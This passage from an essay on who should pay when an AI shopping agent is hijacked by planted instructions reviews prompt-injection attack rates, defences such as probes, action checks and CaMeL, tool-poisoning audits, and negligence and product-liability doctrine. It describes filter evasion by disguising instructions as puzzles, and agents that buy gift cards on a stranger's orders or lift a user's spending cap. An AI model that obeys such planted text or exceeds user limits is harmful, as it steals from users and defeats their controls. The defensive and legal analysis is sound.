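A vendor's choice of model may be its most effective single precaution, as the gap between 1 per cent and 24 to 53 per cent suggests. The safer model may cost more to run, but cheaper models seem to be catching up. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which is built for the kind of quick, repetitive work a shopping agent does. But newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 in several settings, according to the Opus 4.8 card, and relied on safeguards in its products to make up the difference.

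#### Filtering what comes in

Those safeguards include what Anthropic calls probes, which inspect the text a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Anthropic tested them against the stronger version of Shade. The last column, calculated from Anthropic's figures, is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probes prevented.

| Model (with extended reasoning on) | Attacks succeeding without probes | With probes | Share prevented |
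|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% |

Ana's table assumed that a vendor's checks stop 80 per cent of hijacks whatever the developer has done. The figure for Opus 5 happens to match, but the figure for Sonnet 5 is much lower. Sonnet 5 already resisted most of the attacks, and the probes caught few of those that remained. Multiplying the two effects, as the table did, would overstate the protection for Sonnet 5.

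*Beyond guardrails*, from the business software company Red Hat, points out that an attacker can disguise an instruction as a puzzle or a role-play that a small filter model can't decode but the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat says filters, like the firewalls that companies put in front of insecure web applications, are useful against known attacks but no substitute for a secure design.

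#### Checking what goes out

A vendor can also check the agent's actions. This is more promising in Ana's case because the thief always needs a payment or a message to leave her account, whatever form the hostile text takes. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a second model that blocks dangerous-looking actions. In Anthropic's September browser test, which made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with both defences on, compared with 29 with both off. One attack did succeed against the older Fable 5.

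Zero failures in 110 scenarios is a very good result but a limited one. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. They weren't a random sample, and Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so nobody in this test was trying to get past auto mode in particular.

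Such a check probably costs little. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a check that reads 3,000 tokens about a proposed purchase and writes 100 costs just under three cents. For a user who makes 100 purchases a year, the vendor would pay $2.80, close to the $3 in Ana's table, and a smaller model would be cheaper. Blocking honest purchases by mistake is likely to be a bigger drawback than the price.

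Ordinary code can do some of this without a model. A vendor could require confirmation for every gift card purchase, or refuse to pay for anything in a different category from what the user asked for. Text in a product listing can't override a fixed rule. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and the vendor has to update the rules as thieves move on to other things that are easy to resell.

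#### Designing the agent so that planted text can't choose the action

CaMeL goes further. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It accepts that a model can be fooled and arranges the software around it so that this does less harm. On Ana's request, it would work roughly like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads only Ana's request. It writes a short program: get prices for headphones, pick the cheapest suitable pair, buy it.
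2. Separate software runs the program one line at a time and calls the price-comparison tool. The privileged model never reads what the tool returns.
3. A "quarantined" model extracts the product names and prices from the tool's reply. It has no access to tools, so it can't buy anything even if the hidden text takes it in completely.
4. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it. The labels stay attached when the program combines or copies the data.
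5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against written rules. A rule might say that a delivery address must come from Ana herself. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks her.

CaMeL limits a thief to actions that fit the user's plan. The program contains no step for buying gift cards, and the hidden text can't add one, but it can still corrupt the data. A planted listing could show a false low price and steer Ana to a dishonest shop, and the purchase would look exactly like what she asked for.

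The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The seven-point loss seems small, though AgentDojo probably understates it, because its tasks are fairly short and an agent can plan most of them before reading anything. The design doesn't work for a request such as "do whatever the email from my landlord asks", because the plan depends on untrusted text.

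CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Suppose an errand normally reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, that costs 48 cents, and tripling it adds about 96 cents. Over 100 errands a year, the extra cost would be $96, almost five times Ana's expected loss of $20. A model at a tenth of the price would reduce the extra cost to $9.60, which is still more than the payment checks cost. For an agent that handles a company's bank account, the extra cost might be worth paying with either model.

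Google has adopted part of the idea. In December 2025 it described the defences of its Chrome browser agent and named CaMeL as one inspiration. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal, and receives a description of the action but not the web page's text. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent may read or act on during a task, and asks the user before a purchase. This is less strict than CaMeL, since the main model still reads the page and plans as it goes, but it fits the way people browse. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Both companies seem to have chosen a reviewer that usually catches bad actions over a design that rules some actions out but completes fewer tasks.

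The vendor also lacks some information. Even if it has a record of the whole session, it may not know whether Ana wanted gift cards, because people sometimes change their minds halfway through an errand. It can inspect what a remote tool sends back, but not the tool's code.

### Can anyone remove the flaw?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it may never be possible to prevent hijacks completely. He contrasts language models with certain processors, which tag each part of memory with its purpose and enforce the separation. The Record reports that he advises treating the danger as a "residual risk" and managing it through careful design and operation. That may mean not using agents for some jobs. He also mentioned a proposed fix whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

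AI laboratories' statements about prompt injection vary with the occasion. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article covers Anthropic's test of 129 browser scenarios, in which no attack succeeded. Boris Cherny of Anthropic was more excited by this result than by any of Opus 5's other scores and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

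These statements are compatible because David C is talking about a guarantee and Cherny is talking about a rate. A rate can fall a long way without anyone being able to promise that it will stay low against a new attacker, as the two versions of Shade showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of the company's wider alignment tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

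CaMeL also weakens the pessimistic view somewhat. It doesn't fix the flaw in the model, but it does prevent planted text from adding a payment to the plan. So even if the flaw is permanent, a vendor can't conclude from that alone that a particular loss was unavoidable. Whether leaving out such a design is careless, or makes the product defective, is a separate legal question.

### The site that exposes the tool

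A marketplace can examine tools before it lists them, scan them automatically, verify who published them and remove bad ones. Audits suggest that there are many bad tools to find. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and flagged 5.5 per cent for "tool poisoning", meaning hostile or misleading text in a tool's description. In February 2026 the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign.

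That last detail is encouraging because a marketplace that catches one campaign can remove hundreds of tools at once. But ClawHub's later scanning missed the five skills that Unit 42 found. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after measurement, so the 30 per cent reduction in Ana's table remains a guess.

In the version of Ana's case where the stranger wrote the tool, vetting could catch it if the hostile text is there on the day of the inspection. But the tool might still pass by sending harmless replies to the marketplace's scanner and hostile ones to everyone else.

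A digital signature might help if an intruder altered an honest company's tool. It proves that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose a file swapped on the marketplace's computers, but it wouldn't have helped with Amazon Q, because Amazon's own release process shipped the altered code. The toolmaker is better placed to prevent that kind of attack, in this case by taking the routine precaution of giving an access token only the permissions it needs.

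If a seller planted the text in a product listing, inspecting the tool won't prevent the hijack. The shopping site could scan what sellers write or label it in a machine-readable form. Because the model receives the label and the listing in the same run of text, the label does little unless the vendor's software enforces it, as CaMeL's does.

Human review is expensive for a free registry. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour spent one hour on each of the 15,465 MCP servers that OX indexed, one pass would cost about $1.5 million, and the reviews would start to go out of date as soon as a toolmaker changed something. A paid app store with a million users could absorb that cost, at $1.50 per user, but a volunteer project couldn't. Removing a server from the registry is much cheaper, but it happens after somebody has noticed the harm and may not reach copies people have already installed.

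### The user

Ana's most obvious precaution is to read what she approves, but people are bad at this. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. In the accompanying survey, just 3 per cent correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic was worried about approval fatigue, and built auto mode partly to give users fewer requests to approve.

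Fatigue is almost inevitable because so few approval requests are bad. Suppose Ana's agent runs 100 errands a year and asks for approval three times on each. At a 2 per cent annual risk, she faces one hijack every 50 years on average, or one bad request in 15,000. Very few people could stay alert through that many requests, and doing so would be a poor use of their time.

How the vendor words the request matters too. "Buy $1,000 of gift cards for a recipient you haven't used before?" would stop most people, but "Continue to checkout?" wouldn't. Ana also can't count on noticing anything strange in the conversation afterwards, since all 8,648 successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition left the user with an ordinary-looking response.

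A spending limit is a far better use of her effort. The Cornell Tech and Yale researchers found that nine of ten models lifted a cap the user had set, so the model shouldn't be what enforces the limit. If the card issuer or the vendor's payment code enforces a limit of $200 a month, a hijacked agent can't spend $1,000. The limit has to apply to the month's total, because a thief could get around a per-purchase limit by making several small purchases.

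Using the figures in Ana's table, such a spending limit cuts her expected loss from $20 to $4. If setting it up and occasionally raising it takes $2 of her time a year, the total is $6, compared with $7 when the vendor acts alone and $6.20 when the vendor and the developer both act. Users can therefore do something useful, but Ana can set a limit only if a company offers one that works, and the vendor could switch it on for everybody by default at almost no cost. A spending limit also doesn't protect her files. To protect those, she has to decide which accounts to connect, and each one she leaves out makes the agent less useful.

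### Who is best placed

The agent vendor ranks first on control and information combined. It picks the model, sets the permissions, words the approval requests and can check a payment before it goes out. It can also make up for some weaknesses in every other party, including a careless user and a marketplace that vets nothing. I'm fairly confident in ranking the vendor first for payments, although nearly all the numbers on vendors' safeguards come from Anthropic, which trains its own models and knows them better than an independent vendor could.

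The developer ranks second, after the vendor, but the gap between them is much less certain. In Anthropic's figures for the standard test, changing the model makes more difference than adding any filter, which could be an argument for putting the developer first. But the vendor chooses the model and knows how much its users could lose from a mistake. The order could reverse if a small vendor can afford only one of the available models, or if the developer both hosts the model and supplies the filters.

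Marketplaces and users are harder to rank. A marketplace is in a good position to stop a tool that was hostile from the start, but it can do almost nothing about a planted product listing. Users are bad at checking approval requests but quite good at setting limits. No published study compares the two, so any ranking of them is a guess, and it would probably change with the kind of hijack.

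## Negligence when a stranger commits the crime

If Ana sues, she will probably start with negligence, the general rule that people who carelessly cause harm must pay for it. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and took too little care. She also has to prove that this carelessness was both a factual cause of her loss and a legal cause (one closely enough connected to the loss to justify liability), and that courts allow recovery for the kind of loss she suffered.

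A negligence claim is harder at nearly every step when a thief caused the loss. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, describes two defences common in such cases. A defendant can argue that it had no duty to protect anyone from a criminal, and that the crime displaced its own carelessness as the legal cause of the harm.

In the United States this is mostly state law made by judges, so it varies from state to state. Courts often rely on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

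### Whether anyone owed Ana a duty

People ordinarily have no duty to protect others from criminals. In a landlord case reprinted in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, the judges thought it fundamentally unfair to hold private citizens responsible for crimes they had no reason to expect. But the no-duty rule is much weaker when the defendant created the danger.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania relied on that difference in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves stole the names, social security numbers and bank details of 62,000 current and former employees from UPMC, a medical centre, and used them to file false tax returns. The employees said that UPMC had required them to hand over the data and had then stored it without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. UPMC replied that it had merely possessed the data and failed to stop a crime. The court held that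 UPMC had acted by collecting and storing the data, and therefore owed the employees ordinary care. According to Ropes & Gray's *Pennsylvania High Court Decision Data Breach Increases Litigation Risk Companies Personal Data* (2019), this was the first state supreme court to formally recognise such a duty.

The lower courts had dismissed the claim, partly because no company can prevent every breach. An agent vendor could make the same argument, since planted instructions have no complete fix. A dissenting judge in the intermediate court had already answered that a duty can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent all harm.

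Ana's vendor stored her card, let software spend from it, and had that software read text written by strangers. The vendor's conduct was at least as active as UPMC's, although Ana signed up by choice, while UPMC's employees had to supply their data to keep their jobs. The developer is less directly involved. It trained a model that can treat a stranger's text as an order, but it may not know that anyone has connected the model to a payment card. Herbosch writes that software developers typically owe duties to make reliable software and to give adequate instructions for using it. The site's duty depends on whether it wrote, listed or merely hosted the hostile material.

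### Whether they were careless

On the invented figures, a vendor clearly fails the Hand formula if it saved $3 by leaving out payment checks that would have prevented $16 of losses. A developer that skipped its training also clearly fails, whether or not the vendor had acted. A site that skipped vetting fails only if the vendor and developer had done little.

A real court wouldn't have such neat figures and would probably also look at what comparable companies do. Herbosch notes that a developer isn't negligent merely because a competitor's system performs better. A large gap still needs explaining, especially if the safer model costs about the same. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that the law on negligent hiring could extend to someone who carelessly selects an AI agent. They focus on harm to third parties, but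 Ana could make a similar argument against a vendor that gave her card to an easily hijacked model.

Following industry practice isn't a complete defence either, as *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes. It cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Judge Hand held tug owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard for agents to rise quickly, so letting an agent act with little oversight may seem reasonable now but negligent in a few years.

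Publishing attack rates proves that a developer knew about the danger, but it also partly meets the developer's duty to inform vendors. A vendor that read the rates before connecting a payment card can hardly claim that it wasn't warned.

### Whether more care would have saved the money

Ana must also show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented her loss. This standard can produce odd results when precautions only reduce a risk. Each row of the table below is a separate lawsuit in which only one party was careless, and the percentages come from the earlier invented figures.

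| Careless party | Chance its precaution would have stopped the hijack | Award under the usual rule | Award for a lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 80% | $1,000 | $800 |
| Developer | 50% | $0 | $500 |
| Site | 30% | $0 | $300 |

The usual rule requires more than an even chance, so the developer is not liable. The site is not liable either, even if $2 of vetting per user would have prevented $6 of losses. A site that expects to lose no lawsuits has no reason to spend the $2.

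The last column applies a doctrine called loss of chance, which compensates the victim for the reduced probability of a good outcome. At a 2 per cent risk of a hijack, the site would expect to pay 0.02 × $300, or $6 per user, which equals the loss its vetting would have prevented. Herbosch would like courts to use such approaches for AI, but courts mainly use them in medical malpractice cases.

Ana may not have to rely on averages, though. An engineer can often feed the same hostile text to the same agent with the missing check switched on, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again to see if better care would have helped. If the check blocks the payment in 95 of 100 runs, that is much better evidence than the check's general success rate. The developer's precaution is harder to test this way because somebody would have to train another version of the model.

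### When the crime breaks the chain

Even if better care would have saved Ana's money, a defendant can argue that the thief's decision to steal was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a deliberate crime is a superseding cause unless the careless party realised, or should have realised, that it was likely to create an opportunity for such a crime and that someone might take it.

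Section 449 covers conduct that is careless because of what someone else might do. If a hotel is careless to leave guests' rooms unlocked because thieves might come in, it can't excuse itself by blaming a thief who does.

The Restatement (Third) reaches much the same result more directly. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, even when another person's independent act also contributed.

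In *Johnston v. Harris* (1972), the Michigan Supreme Court applied the older sections to a building. An elderly tenant came home to his four-unit apartment house in Detroit one evening in October 1965. As he reached for the front door, a young man who had been waiting in the dim, unlocked vestibule jerked it open, hit him and robbed him. The tenant sued over the lighting and the lock, and called an expert who linked poor lighting to crime at night.

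The intermediate court thought the plaintiff had shown a duty and a breach but had not adequately proved legal cause. The supreme court thought the lower court had read his claim too narrowly. He argued that dark, unlocked entrances in a high-crime area attract robbers, so the landlord had in effect set a trap. On that theory, the landlord was negligent because the entrances created a risk of the kind of robbery that occurred.

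The same reasoning applies well to Ana's vendor. People expect a vendor to check payments largely because thieves may try to trigger them, so a theft is a poor excuse for having no checks. This holds whether the thief wrote the tool, altered an honest company's tool or planted text in a product listing. In the data-breach case, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania quoted a Restatement comment that mentions property that offers "a peculiar temptation or opportunity for intentional interference". A payment card controlled by software that sometimes follows strangers' instructions seems a good example.

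A vendor also can't easily claim to be surprised by these attacks, because AI companies warn about them and publish how often they succeed. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about any risk identified in its own system's logs or risk assessments. A company that tested less would have fewer incriminating records, but it would still be judged on what it should have realised.

Some crimes do relieve a careless vendor of liability. Suppose the vendor's careless update crashes the agent, so Ana walks to a shop for her headphones and someone robs her on the way. The update was careless because it could lose orders or waste customers' time, not because it could expose them to street robbery, so the vendor wouldn't owe her for the robbery.

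Mukherjee and Chang apply the scope-of-risk test to AI, but they consider the acts of users, not outside thieves. They argue that if a developer's design hides what an agent is doing, the user's failure to step in can't be a superseding cause, because it is a foreseeable result of the design. This helps Ana, who never saw the planted text. They also say that a user who deliberately gets around a robust safeguard may be an unforeseeable intervening cause. A vendor would gain little by extending this point to a thief, because a vendor with robust safeguards probably wasn't careless in the first place, and a thief who got past weaker ones used the weakness that made the vendor careless.

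Not all courts hold people this responsible for other people's crimes. A dissenting judge in the Detroit case argued that public safety was the government's job, and later Michigan decisions made similar arguments. Pennsylvania landlords have no general duty to protect tenants from crime, so the Detroit tenant might have lost there. Herbosch also cites critics of "enabling torts", the theory that someone can be liable for making another person's wrong possible. Ana's argument is stronger than the tenant's because the vendor's own software made the payment.

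### The bar on purely financial loss

Ana lost money but suffered no injury or damage to her property. Many American courts refuse to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, under the economic loss rule. One reason is that a single careless act can cost many people money, such as the suppliers and customers of a factory that has to close. Another is that people with a contract can use it to decide who bears a financial risk.

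Pennsylvania's version of the economic loss rule depends on where the duty comes from. A victim can sue in negligence for purely financial loss if the duty would exist without a contract, but has to sue under the contract if the duty comes only from there. UPMC's employees could sue in negligence because UPMC's duty to look after their data didn't depend on a contract.

The rule gives the vendor and the developer different defenses against Ana. The vendor is best placed to prevent hijacks, but it has a contract with her and will argue that any duty to check payments came from that contract. She would answer that the vendor had to take care with her card whatever the contract said. If the developer has no contract with her, as may be the case, it can't make the vendor's argument, but in a state with a stricter rule it can argue that she lost only money. UPMC told the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania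 that most jurisdictions had dismissed negligence claims over data breaches on this ground. UPMC was arguing its own side, but its count suggests that Ana's chances depend heavily on where she sues.

Even strict states allow exceptions, commonly for professionals such as lawyers and accountants, and for careless misstatements that someone relies on. In 2005, Pennsylvania's supreme court let a building contractor sue a school's architect over misleading plans, although the two had no contract with each other.

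In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied the rule on careless misstatements to an airline whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Ana could try a similar claim if her vendor had assured her that it checked every payment when it didn't. If the vendor had only warned her that attacks sometimes succeed, she would have no false statement to complain about.

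### Writing, listing and hosting

A site that wrote a hostile tool is the thief, and Ana can sue it for fraud. If the site wrote a legitimate tool but carelessly let an intruder alter it, she can sue the site as she would any other toolmaker.

More often, a marketplace lists a tool that someone else wrote. Ana could argue that the marketplace invited people to connect the tool to their agents and skipped inexpensive checks that would have shown it was malicious. Her claim is weaker against a shopping site that only displayed a seller's description, because the text may be harmless to human readers and the site didn't build the agent that followed it.

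In the United States, both kinds of site have another defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection generally applies even if the service knew about the harmful material. It covers negligence claims that amount to saying a site should have screened or removed a stranger's post, so it probably protects the shopping site in Ana's case.

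Section 230 may also protect a tool marketplace. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the statute barred claims that Apple should have kept a fake cryptocurrency wallet out of its App Store. A hostile tool listed in a marketplace seems much like that wallet.

A service loses this protection for material that it helped to create. Under the leading test, which Mukherjee and Chang discuss, that means it "materially contributed" to what made the content illegal. Writing a tool's description might qualify if the description contained the hostile instructions, but listing the tool under "shopping" wouldn't. A marketplace is also responsible for its own statements, such as a false claim that it has vetted everything it lists.

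Section 230 doesn't cover claims about a company's own product design either. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court let the claim proceed because it concerned what Snap had built. A marketplace that runs a tool on its own servers, or builds it into an agent, is therefore more exposed to such claims than one that only links to it.

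The vendor might also use section 230 as a defense, since a stranger wrote the planted text. That shouldn't work against Ana, because she is complaining about the purchase, not the publication of the text. However, Mukherjee and Chang describe the statute's application to generative AI as contested.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) also protects hosts, but only conditionally. A host isn't liable for illegal material stored by a user if it doesn't know about the material. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the material or block access to keep its protection. The Act doesn't require hosts to monitor everything they store.

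A European marketplace that ignored a security firm's report about a hostile tool could therefore lose its protection, while an American one probably wouldn't. Even without that protection, the marketplace would be liable only if Ana proved her case under national law.

The European protection covers storage, so it probably doesn't extend to a tool the site operates itself. Consumer law can also apply to a marketplace that makes an outside trader's product look like its own. These rules give a site little reason to look for hostile tools, and under the American rule it has little legal reason even to respond to reports of them.

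### Blaming the AI, and suing the company behind it

The airline in the Canadian case also argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the tribunal rejected this. California has gone further with AB 316, a statute in force since 1 January 2026, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under it, Ana's vendor couldn't argue that the agent chose to buy the gift cards by itself. But AB 316 is less useful in a hijack than in other accidents, because a vendor that blames a human thief is making a different argument.

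*Mobley v. Workday* bears on whether a victim can sue the company that supplied an AI tool as well as the one that used it. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. A federal court in California allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. Frankfurt Kurnit takes this as a sign that AI vendors can be directly liable, not only the businesses that use their products.

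In Ana's case, the developer is in Workday's position, since it supplies the vendor but may never deal with her. The comparison is imperfect because American employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and negligence law has no such definition. Ana would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty. She doesn't need *Mobley* to sue the vendor, because she deals with it directly.

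The private lawsuits that Axios surveyed in August 2026 all concerned harms other than agent hijacking, including deaths and mental distress that plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT, and health insurers' refusals to pay for care. *Amazon v. Perplexity* did involve a shopping agent, but the dispute was about access. In March 2026 a judge ordered a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's Comet agent, which had logged in to Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The case had gone to a federal appeals court by mid-2026. If the ruling survives, shopping sites will have a strong legal means of keeping agents out, but the ruling doesn't settle who pays when an agent they let in is hijacked.

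### Whether AI is too opaque for negligence

Some scholars doubt that negligence suits AI. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system's autonomy can obscure what its maker could have foreseen and what care the maker should have taken. Gabison and Xian report that many writers want strict liability for AI failures because the systems are opaque. They add that strict liability would fit the cheapest cost avoider test, since users often can't spot or fix a defect.

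Herbosch thinks these worries are exaggerated. Negligence requires a defendant to foresee the general category of harm, not the precise way it comes about. Everyone in the industry knows that some text might cause an agent to enable a theft, even though nobody can predict the exact wording. He concedes that this could change if future systems' behavior makes even the category of harm unpredictable.

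His side of this argument is stronger in Ana's case, because a court can see what went wrong without knowing what happened inside the model. She asked for headphones, and the agent bought gift cards after reading a stranger's instructions. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is a little weaker for a hijack, because even a careful vendor's agent will sometimes be hijacked.

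Mukherjee and Chang also keep fault as a basis for liability. They propose that courts examine what a system was built to pursue, which risks had been flagged in its records, and how good its safeguards were. In Ana's case, most of that evidence would be in the vendor's and developer's files, so the opacity that hurts her is mostly the companies'. She needs to know whether the payment check was running that day and whether engineers had warned about gift cards, and finding out could cost more than the $1,000 she lost. UPMC's employees dealt with this problem by suing as a group, which might also work for many customers harmed by the same missing check.

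Herbosch defends negligence as workable, but he would make developers strictly liable in most cases, with exceptions such as harm from a deployer's informed choice. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

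A more modest change would make the companies prove that they were careful. The European Union considered shifting the burden of proof for AI this way but abandoned the proposal. Herbosch thinks even a partial shift would encourage companies to keep detailed logs, and that a company without them may already struggle to show that it took care.

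## Product liability and the debate over insecure software

Courts judge a company's conduct in a negligence case, but its product in a product liability case. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. American courts adopted this rule in the 1960s, partly because buyers can't inspect the factory. Ana can't inspect her agent either, yet software makers have mostly escaped this kind of liability, even for security flaws they knew about.

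### Why software makers have seldom paid

Most software comes with a licence that the user accepts by clicking a button. The licence typically supplies the program "as is" and limits what the maker will pay if something goes wrong. American courts usually enforce such terms. In *M.A. Mortenson Co v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in Timberline's program made a building contractor's bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had sent some customers a newer version. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited the contractor's recovery to the licence fee. If Ana pays $20 a month for her agent and the terms cap damages at a month's fees, she can recover only $20 of her $1,000.

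A cap on damages may not protect a company that was grossly negligent, meaning its carelessness went far beyond an ordinary lapse. Delta Air Lines is making this argument in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and claims more than $500 million in losses. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, CrowdStrike argued that both its contract with Delta and Georgia law capped the damages. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of the case proceed, pointing to Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. The surviving claims include gross negligence and computer trespass. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's claim that CrowdStrike installed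 the update without Delta's knowledge or consent.

The judge decided only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim. There seems to have been no major ruling in Delta's case since May 2025, and SecurityWeek described the dispute as ongoing when it covered the dismissal of a separate suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders. A vendor that gave an agent Ana's card with no payment checks might be about as exposed to liability as a company that shipped an untested update, while a vendor whose checks failed once would be much less exposed.

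Software makers also argue that they don't sell products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different. Social media companies now argue that their platforms are services. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes how people suing them over addiction try to avoid this defense by basing their claims on design features, such as endless scrolling, rather than the content of posts.

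*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied that reasoning to AI. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She argued for strict liability, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app could be a product, at least for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The families in this and related cases also sued Google, alleging that it had substantially participated in developing the technology, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*.

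No jury or appeals court reviewed that ruling. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, and the court filings that Fortune (2026) describes contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. One trial judge's early decision doesn't bind other courts, and Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time. On this point Ana's position is stronger than Garcia's, because Ana is complaining about a purchase, not about anything the agent told her.

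The remaining difficulty is proof. A victim of insecure software usually has to find a flaw in code she can't read, then show that the thief used that flaw and not some other way in. Hijacked agents are unusual because nobody disputes that the flaw exists, but Ana would have trouble proving that it makes her agent defective when every competing agent has it too.

### The argument for making them pay

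Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has argued for software liability since the early 2000s, with reasoning close to Calabresi's. A company that releases a product early wins customers, and if the product is insecure, most of the damage falls on other people. Buyers can't judge security, so they don't pay extra for it. He wanted the companies that write the software to bear those losses, and expected insurers to push them towards better practices by charging careless companies more.

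The Biden administration adopted much of this argument in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It proposed a law, which Congress did not pass, to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and to set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Responsibility would have fallen on whoever was best able to prevent harm, not on end users or on volunteers whose free components ended up in commercial products.

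The strategy also proposed a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability if it followed recognised practices for secure development. The idea is appealing partly because a court could apply it by checking the company's records against a list, without hearing experts argue about how much testing was enough.

A safe harbour for agents would be hard to write, though. If it required a low score on a standard set of attacks, companies would train for that set and thieves would switch to tailored attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues. A list of practices would last longer. It might require a payment check separate from the model, a spending limit the model can't lift, and regular testing by people who know the defences. But a company that had done everything on the list would have no legal reason to look for anything better, the same weakness Shavell found in negligence.

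In *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders extend the argument to AI. They want the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company is responsible for its AI as it would be for an employee. They accept that this could make many uses of AI unprofitable. They also ask whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility when its AI buys something the customer doesn't want.

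Their principle works best when a company deploys an AI to deal with the public, as an airline does with a chatbot. Ana's case is less clear because she also deployed the agent, in a sense, when she gave it her card and sent it shopping. A vendor could use the same principle to argue against her.

### Objections to software liability

Critics of software liability point out that software, unlike a bridge, faces attackers who study it for weak points and share what they find. A program can be secure on the day of its release and insecure a month later without anyone having changed it, so a company could have to pay for an attack that no reasonable amount of work would have stopped. This is a good reason not to treat every successful attack as proof of carelessness, but a weaker reason to leave the loss with the user, since the vendor can update the product in response to a new attack and the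 user can't.

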